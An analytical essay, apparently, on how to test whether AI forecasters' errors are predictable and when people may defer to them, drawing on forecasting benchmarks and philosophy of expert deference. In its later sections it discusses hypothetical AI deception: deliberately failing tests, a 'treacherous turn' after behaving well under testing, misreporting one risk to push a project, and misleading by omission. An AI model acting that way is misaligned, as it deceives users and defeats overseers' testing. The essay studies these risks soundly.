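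The test has to include questions that resolve early. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of 100 volcanoes a 10% chance of erupting this year. By the end of December, 90 of the forecasts have fallen to zero and 10 have risen to 100%. Most of the changes were downward, but the average forecast is still 10%. Leaving out the volcanoes that erupted would make the original forecasts look too high.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a version of the test to the reasoning of six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They used questions from forecasting platforms, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the first model believed the answer at each stage. They then fitted the line

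change in belief = α + M × (earlier belief) + error.

M should be zero if the changes are unpredictable. It was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step, meaning beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions M averaged 0.037, so a belief of 80% rose by about 2 points more per step than a belief of 20%. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the average across all the set-ups. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, no value of M was clearly different from zero.

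M can't show whether the error lies in the earlier or the later belief, but outcomes can. Set-ups with a higher M tended to have worse Brier scores, which suggests that reasoning was making the models overconfident. If so, an observer should move the models' final forecasts back towards 50%.

M also fails to detect the drift from 40% to 50% if every forecast rises by the same 10 points, because α accounts for the whole change. The models in this study received no news while they were reasoning, so the results don't show whether an AI's forecasts drift over weeks as events unfold.

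A system can pass both kinds of test and still err in a consistent direction. The model that gives every student a 70% chance of passing an exam and a 30% chance of failing, when only half pass, would satisfy both tests if it never revised its forecasts. Detecting such a bias requires outcomes, as in the regressions on resolved questions described earlier.

### Conditional and causal questions

An observer could instead assume that an AI's record on questions that resolve soon indicates how well it does on other kinds of question. After talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this is uncertain for several kinds of question.

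A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins the next election, can't be checked if the party loses. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the AIs didn't fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expected gradual improvement, but thought AIs were still worse than the best superforecasters at such questions. They were preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

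This weakness limits one way to correct forecasts that underestimate AI progress, in which a person who expects fast progress asks an AI to assume it and forecast what follows. According to the researchers, an AI told to adopt such a view raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the implications.

A causal forecast is harder still to check. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. A recession follows a weak economy 60% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 50% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, even though the result does not affect that chance. A voter who took these forecasts as advice would wrongly conclude that electing the opposition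 makes a recession more likely, even if the forecaster were perfectly efficient.

An AI could separate the two by forecasting each combination of circumstances, so that the voter could compare a win and a loss with the same economy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander reports no studies of how well it works. Nobody can rerun the election with the other result to check the comparison.

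### Replaying a simulated world

The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which players build and defend empires. Researchers can save a game, continue it many times from that point and record how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing in the saved game, such as whether a player declares war, and measure the effect.

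*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way. A forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future, and the program then runs the game forward to produce the answers. The questions can cover events any number of turns ahead, differences between a world with and without an intervention, or rare disasters for which historical examples would take too long to collect.

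*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), an early study using the benchmark, reports that more capable language models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Its games include wars, conquests and changes of regime, which can break a trend that a model has correctly identified and extended. For each snapshot, models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Romans' treasury will grow, and give a range of possible values for the amount.

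If stronger models do extend trends too confidently, an observer may be able to correct their forecasts, but only if she can recognise the risky games in advance. Any forecaster looks too optimistic when judged only on empires that later collapsed. A test of efficiency therefore has to group games by what was visible at the time of the forecast, such as hostile armies at the border.

The institute's researchers hope that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts is similar in the game and the real world, though nobody expects the game to be as hard to forecast. That is plausible if an AI has difficulty understanding the question, but less so if it has difficulty knowing which circumstances matter, because a game has a limited set of rules and the report lists much of what is relevant. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a later benchmark that also uses Freeciv, warns that good scores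 do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

### Forecasts decades ahead

Alexander knows of one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but people made those forecasts. To test an AI's 25-year forecasts without waiting 25 years, researchers would need an AI whose training data contains nothing about recent decades.

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have built a model of roughly this kind, called talkie. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they trained it only on texts published before 1931. It rated a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 in which steamships take ten days between London and New York. The developers also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise was much higher for events after 1930 and peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s.

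Some later knowledge still got into Talkie's training text, including facts about Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, because old books can carry new prefaces and libraries can record the wrong dates. Talkie is also a small model trained on a limited supply of text, so its failures are little evidence of how well a stronger system would forecast 2060. Because the Second World War affected so many later events, thousands of questions about the decades after 1930 amount to far fewer independent tests.

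### Testing on the past

Developers use the same approach over shorter periods. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting companies give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun them on past questions to see which changes improve the forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how testing on past questions can make a system look better than it is.

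An AI can sometimes infer the answer to a test question from the fact that the answer is already known. Suppose someone in 2025 tests an AI on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way.

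Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff, or find human forecasts on the same question and copy them.

A live test avoids most of these leaks, but it can still reward gambling. Suppose every question in a contest depends on an election that either of two parties is equally likely to win. Ten honest forecasters answer 50% throughout and score 0.25. Two others each treat a different party's victory as certain, so one scores a perfect 0 and the other scores 1. One of the two gamblers always wins, although gambling gives a worse score on average.

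The choice of score can mislead as well. Before a papal election with 100 candidates, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. She looks badly calibrated, because one in five of her favourites won instead of one in ten. But her forecasts are more useful, and her Brier score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

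The Brier score gives little weight to rare events. If an AI gives a 5% chance to disasters that happen 1% of the time, it overstates the risk fivefold, yet lowering its forecast to 1% improves its average score by only 0.0016. An observer who looks only at average scores could easily miss a predictable error about the events that matter most. Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

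### When nobody finds a pattern

Even with fair questions and a suitable score, small biases take a great deal of data to detect. Suppose an AI's probabilities are 2 points too high on average, and the events have about a 50% chance of happening. Each residual then has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average of n independent residuals has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For the bias to be twice the standard error, the observer needs

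n = (2 × 0.5/0.02)² = 2,500 questions.

She would still miss the bias about half the time, because chance could push the observed average below the threshold. To detect it 80% of the time, she must replace the 2 with 2.8, which gives 4,900 questions. If the bias affects only a recognisable tenth of the cases, she needs 49,000 in total. With the 99 questions that Metaculus's professionals and bots both answered in spring 2026, she could reliably detect only a bias of about 14 points or more.

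The observer needs fewer questions if games can be replayed, because she can compare each forecast with a probability instead of a single outcome. If the AI typically misses the true probability by 10 points, the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and about 200 saved games are enough. She would have to play each one from its saved position perhaps a thousand times.

More data won't help if nobody thinks of the right pattern to look for. Nobody reported KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups until nearly four years after the program's release. In the tests on Leela, a search program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no errors doesn't mean there are none. A failed search supports the claim that an AI is efficient relative to the people and programs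 that searched, with the data and time they had, but a better-equipped observer might still find errors.

Researchers could measure how well the searchers find biases by planting known ones in a copy of the AI's forecasts. If the searchers find 45 of 50 planted biases but no others, the AI probably has few biases of that kind. If they find only 5, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the AI has few. But someone has to think of a bias to plant it, so this test can't measure how well the searchers would find a kind of error that nobody has imagined.

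## What the claim licenses about deferring to an AI

Nobody can prove that an AI has no predictable errors, but people still have to decide what to do with its answers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "principle of epistemic deference". *Principle of epistemic deference* (Pablo, 2022), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises it as the view that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

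This reason is about accuracy, which justifies giving the AI's estimate a lot of weight but not adopting it unchanged. In the earlier example with independent errors, the AI's mean squared error was a quarter of the human's. Yet when the AI estimated 100 and she estimated 110, the best estimate she could make from both numbers was 102.

Efficiency justifies adopting the AI's estimate, but only because believing the AI is efficient is nearly the same as adopting its estimate. An observer who expects the AI's error to average zero already takes its estimate as her own. If she doubts that she should adopt the estimate, she will also doubt that the AI is efficient relative to her, so asserting its efficiency gives her no new reason to defer. She needs a reason to believe the AI is efficient, such as a good record on similar questions or a thorough search that found no pattern in its errors.

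### What makes something an expert

Philosophers reached almost the same condition by asking what it means to treat something as an expert. In 1988, Haim Gaifman called a set of probabilities an expert for you if learning that it gives a statement probability t would lead you to give it probability t as well. Write π for your probabilities, P for the expert's and q for the statement:

π(q | P(q) = t) = t.

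Bas van Fraassen had proposed a rule of this kind, which he called Reflection, for your own future opinions in 1984. If you are sure that by tomorrow you will have good reason to put the chance of rain at 70%, you should put it at 70% now. Samuelson's theorem applies the same reasoning to prices. For a yes-or-no question, the formula means that the expert is efficient relative to you, since π already reflects everything you know.

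Ned Hall pointed out in 2004 that an expert can deserve deference for two reasons. A "database expert" knows everything you know and more, so you can adopt her opinion as it stands. An "analyst expert" is better than you at judging what evidence shows but may lack some of your evidence, so you should adopt the opinion she would have if she knew what you know.

A superintelligence could be the best analyst in the world without knowing that a particular patient has stopped taking her pills. Her doctor should tell it about the pills and ask again, rather than adopt or ignore its first diagnosis.

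### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Reflection fails when an expert doubts her own expertise. Suppose you want to defer to whichever of two AIs is the better judge, and the better one is only 70% sure that it is better. If you learn which AI is better, you are certain that it is, but Reflection requires you to adopt the AI's own 70% confidence. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts "modest" in *Deference Done Better*.

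Hall and others had suggested a repair in the 1990s. Under their principle, New Reflection, you adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. This removes the contradiction but allows deference to people who are always wrong. Suppose either a or b is true, and the expert always gives the true one a 20% chance. You know that she favours the wrong answer, but if she learned her own opinions, she could work out the truth from them just as you could. You therefore satisfy New Reflection, even though you would be foolish to let her bet for you.

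Dorst and colleagues make the betting test their definition. You defer to an expert if, for every decision, you would rather let her opinions decide than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t,

where E(X) is the expert's estimate and E_π is your expectation. So if all you learn is that she puts the quantity at t or more, you should put it at t or more as well.

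Real experts are usually worth deferring to only on some questions. In that case, Total Trust is weaker than efficiency even if the expert has no doubts about herself. In an example adapted from the paper, an AI gives the probability that the answer to each of a set of yes-or-no questions is yes. It gives 100% on a quarter of them, and the answer is always yes. It gives 0% on another quarter, and the answer is always no. It gives 60% on the remaining half, but the answer is yes only half the time. You know nothing about any of the questions and would give 50% on each.

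Suppose someone offers you, on each question, a ticket that costs 55 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes. On your own judgment you would never buy, so you would make nothing. If the AI decides for you, it buys whenever it forecasts 60% or 100%, and you gain about 9 cents a question on average. You satisfy Total Trust towards this AI on these questions, so you should let it decide. But if you can see its forecast first and you know its record, you should lower each 60% to 50%. You would then buy only when it forecasts 100%, and gain about 11 cents a question. Total Trust is therefore enough to justify delegating to the AI, but not to justify adopting its figures, which requires efficiency.

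A better Brier score doesn't justify even delegation. Suppose another AI says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, and the answer it favours is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.17, which beats the 0.25 you would get by always saying 50%. But if a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens costs 85 cents, the AI buys one whenever it says 90% and loses 5 cents on average each time, so you would do better by not buying.

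Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They note that expecting only a better Brier score entails no interesting principle of deference. If Bostrom's premise held on all those measures, it would justify letting a superintelligence decide for us when we can't correct its estimates, but the premise would not show that those estimates are impossible to correct.

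### Disagreements that both sides can foresee

The principles above apply once you have decided who the expert is. A theorem by the economist Robin Hanson covers two parties who haven't settled that. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, shows that if two rational agents start from the same prior, neither can publicly predict the direction in which the other will disagree. (A prior is the set of probabilities someone would hold before seeing any evidence.)

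For example, an engineer might tell an AI, "I expect this bridge to cost $50 million, and once you've read the survey you'll give a lower figure." Write X for the true cost, X₁ for her estimate, X₂ for the AI's later estimate and s for her announcement. Both of them know s, and with a common prior each estimate is an expectation of X given s and whatever else its owner knows. Averaging over the other things each might know gives

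E[X₁ | s] = E[X | s] = E[X₂ | s].

The AI's later estimate therefore can't be lower than hers on average, and her announcement was a mistake. If she has good reason to expect a lower estimate, she should lower her own now. If the AI is going to overlook something she knows, her announcement should lead it to raise its estimate.

The theorem is symmetrical, so it gives the engineer no more reason to move to the AI's estimate than it gives the AI to move to hers. It would hold even if both were ignorant, as long as they had the same prior. But it does imply that a disagreement both sides can predict needs an explanation. One of them may be reasoning badly or not listening, or they may have started from different priors.

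A person and an AI may well have different priors, since the person's come from an upbringing and the AI's from training. According to Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), someone who keeps a prior that she knows another agent doesn't share must believe that her own prior would have been different only if the relevant chances had been different, while variations in the other agent's prior have no such connection with the truth. Few people could say this of their upbringing, but sometimes a person can point to a fault in the AI's training, as the geologist could point to the laboratory instrument that made rocks look too old.

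Real agents can't do all the calculations that the 2002 theorem assumes. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), Hanson considers two agents who would like to reason perfectly but lack the computing power. If they meet some simple consistency requirements, they can knowingly keep disagreeing about a quantity only if they also disagree about an average error, which doesn't depend on the state of the world. So a lasting disagreement between a person and an AI is partly a disagreement about which of them is biased. A record of past estimates can help settle this for questions whose answers eventually become known.

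### What efficiency leaves open

Efficiency is a property of an AI's estimates, but people see only its reports, which may differ from them. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, quotes a warning from Bostrom's book that an AI might understate its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests. A good record on ordinary questions might not expose such behaviour. Suppose an AI reports its beliefs honestly on 99 questions out of 100. On the hundredth, it wants a project to go ahead, so it reports a 10% risk of failure when it correctly believes the risk is 30%. The lie worsens its average Brier score by 0.0004. Its beliefs may be efficient relative to all of humanity, but anyone who knows what it wants can correct that report.

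Efficiency in one domain also doesn't guarantee efficiency in another. Dorst and colleagues remark that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Efficiency in the second domain depends on whether the process that removed errors in the first also operates there. An AI that has learned from thousands of questions that resolve within months has had no comparable feedback on its forecasts for 2060.

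If the AI can choose which questions to answer, its record may make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose it answers 800 of 1,000 questions without bias and declines the other 200 because it finds them hard, and its estimates on those 200 would have been 20 points too high. The published record shows no bias, but a user who presses the AI to answer a question it would rather decline has no reason to rely on that record. The AI could also mislead her without giving a biased answer. It might report the costs of a dam accurately but not mention the villages downstream, leaving her with a much better opinion of the project than the facts support.

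An accurate forecast also doesn't settle what to value. Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that an AI shouldn't tell people how to vote. It could describe what the country might look like under each candidate, then discuss with the voter which outcome she thinks is better. He also imagines an AI telling someone who asks whether to marry that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. That person could accept the figure and still decide that the marriage was worth it.

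### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Philosophers also disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you have heard from an authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief should replace them. Part of her argument is that if the authority is right more often than you are, you do best by copying it, and any compromise between its view and yours risks lowering your accuracy. Jennifer Lackey and others reply that the authority's view is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, which you should weigh with everything else you know.

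The two-forecaster example shows when each side is right. The human does better than copying the AI if she gives her own estimate any weight under 40%, but giving the two estimates equal weight raises her mean squared error from 1 to 1.25. So weighing beats replacement only if she knows roughly how much weight her estimate deserves. If the AI is efficient relative to her estimate, her best weight is zero, and both approaches give the same number.

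*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies the dispute to AI systems that outperform human experts. Lange grants that replacement looks especially attractive for these systems, because some are very accurate in narrow domains and don't get tired. But he thinks the usual objections to replacement are stronger for AI. Users who see an impressive record may assume the system has already considered whatever they know. An AI can also control much of what people read, which makes it harder for them to notice that they are trusting a bad source. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons for it.

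His alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human or AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange presents this as a version of weighing, but in ordinary cases it gives the same result as replacement, because a user who finds none of the four problems defers. The practical difference is whether she keeps looking for them. His second and fourth conditions are signs that the AI may not be efficient relative to her. The third is weaker evidence, because a comparable expert could disagree with an AI whose errors nobody can predict. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify for this default deference, though medical imaging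 programs with rigorous clinical validation come close.

Lange also worries that specialists who always defer will lose the skill to spot an AI's mistakes. Efficiency depends on the observer, so an AI can become efficient relative to a radiologist without improving, if she forgets how to read a scan. A radiologist who had kept in practice could still correct its errors. A hospital that judged the AI only by whether its own staff could improve on its answers would gain confidence in the AI as the staff got worse.

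### If every mistake might be hidden wisdom

Danaher raises a more basic objection to reasoning about minds much greater than ours, by comparing it to a debate about God. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that the suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. "Sceptical theists" reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is pointless", because God may have reasons that we can't grasp.

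Danaher argues that Bostrom reasons the same way about AI. Critics had proposed keeping a new AI in a controlled environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that an AI with harmful goals would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which he called the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in the tests would then be weak evidence of the AI's goals.

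This scepticism could have bad practical consequences. Critics say that a sceptical theist who finds a dying child tied to a tree can't know whether to help, since the suffering might serve some greater good. Similarly, Danaher says, if good behaviour is no evidence of safety, then existing systems might be hiding their abilities (his examples, from 2015, were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson). One response is to reject this as absurd and go back to cautious testing. The other is to accept the scepticism and shut down AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them.

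He objects to inferring good goals from seemingly good behaviour, but the objection also applies to seemingly bad estimates. When a much stronger chess player makes an odd-looking move, Yudkowsky advises us to doubt our own analysis. If we excused every apparent mistake by an AI in the same way, no observation could count against its efficiency.

An apparent mistake can be evidence against an AI's efficiency even before anyone knows the right answer, so deferring to the AI needn't mean excusing every such mistake. Suppose an amateur is 90% sure that a chess program is efficient relative to her. She thinks an efficient program would play a move that looks like a blunder to her once in 100 moves, and a weaker program would do so five times in 100. After one such move, her confidence should fall to about 64%. If the next move also looks like a blunder, it should fall to about 26%.

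A critic can run a stronger test when the answers will later become known. Before they do, she marks 100 of the AI's estimates that look too high to her. If the AI is efficient relative to her, the true values should match the estimates on average, even in this group. If the true values average 5 lower, with a standard error of 1, she has found a predictable error, and the appeal to hidden wisdom has failed. KataGo failed a test of this kind when it rated its ring-shaped groups as safe and then lost them. A sceptical theist can't run such a test, because nobody ever finds out whether a particular instance of suffering was necessary.

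This kind of testing answers the extended objection better than it answers Danaher's original one, because it relies on the AI behaving the same way whether or not anyone can check its answers. An AI that wanted to mislead us could answer honestly on every question we could score and lie about the rest.

### The treaty

Scott Alexander faced the problem when he tried out AI forecasters. He asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently committed much of its money and energy to bringing such a treaty about. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that he had an "uh oh" moment but didn't give up hope, because he thought the question was outside the range of things AI forecasters are probably good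 at. He admits that this is "a bad look" in an essay about how other people will fail to trust AI forecasters enough.

His reason is respectable, and it matches the first of Lange's four conditions. People have tested these systems mostly on questions such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. A question about a new kind of treaty, on a technology that is changing quickly, is different. The two systems also agreed on another long-range question, whether Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. They put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. That suggests the systems don't become erratic on unusual questions, but all three forecasters could be wrong together.

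Still, being outside the tested range is a reason to give a forecast less weight, not to ignore it. Alexander doesn't state his own probability, so suppose it was 20%. Averaging the log-odds of the two AI forecasts gives about 1.5%. If he gave that figure a quarter of the weight, his estimate would fall to about 11%, and with equal weights it would fall to about 6%. He would stay at 20% only if he thought the AI forecasts carried no information.

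Unfamiliarity also doesn't suggest which way the AIs are wrong. Any forecast of 1% has far more room to be too low than too high, including forecasts for the many unlikely treaties that never happen. Alexander also argues that AI experts, including many in his own circles, have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. If the AI forecasters also underrate future progress, they may underrate how alarmed governments will become, and so how likely a treaty is. But faster progress would leave less time to negotiate and could make each side keener to win, so this is weak evidence that 1% is too low.

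He also had a strong motive to find a reason to disagree. A useful check is whether he would have called the question out of range if the answer had been 60%. Anyone can guard against this by deciding which kinds of question to trust an AI on before seeing its answer.

Even if the chance of a treaty is exactly 1%, that doesn't show that the movement should give up. The forecast presumably takes the existing campaign into account, whereas a donor needs to estimate how much her money would change the chance. If a larger campaign would raise the chance to 2%, and she thinks a treaty would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, she might reasonably fund it. The forecast could also lower the chance further if people working for a treaty read it and stopped.
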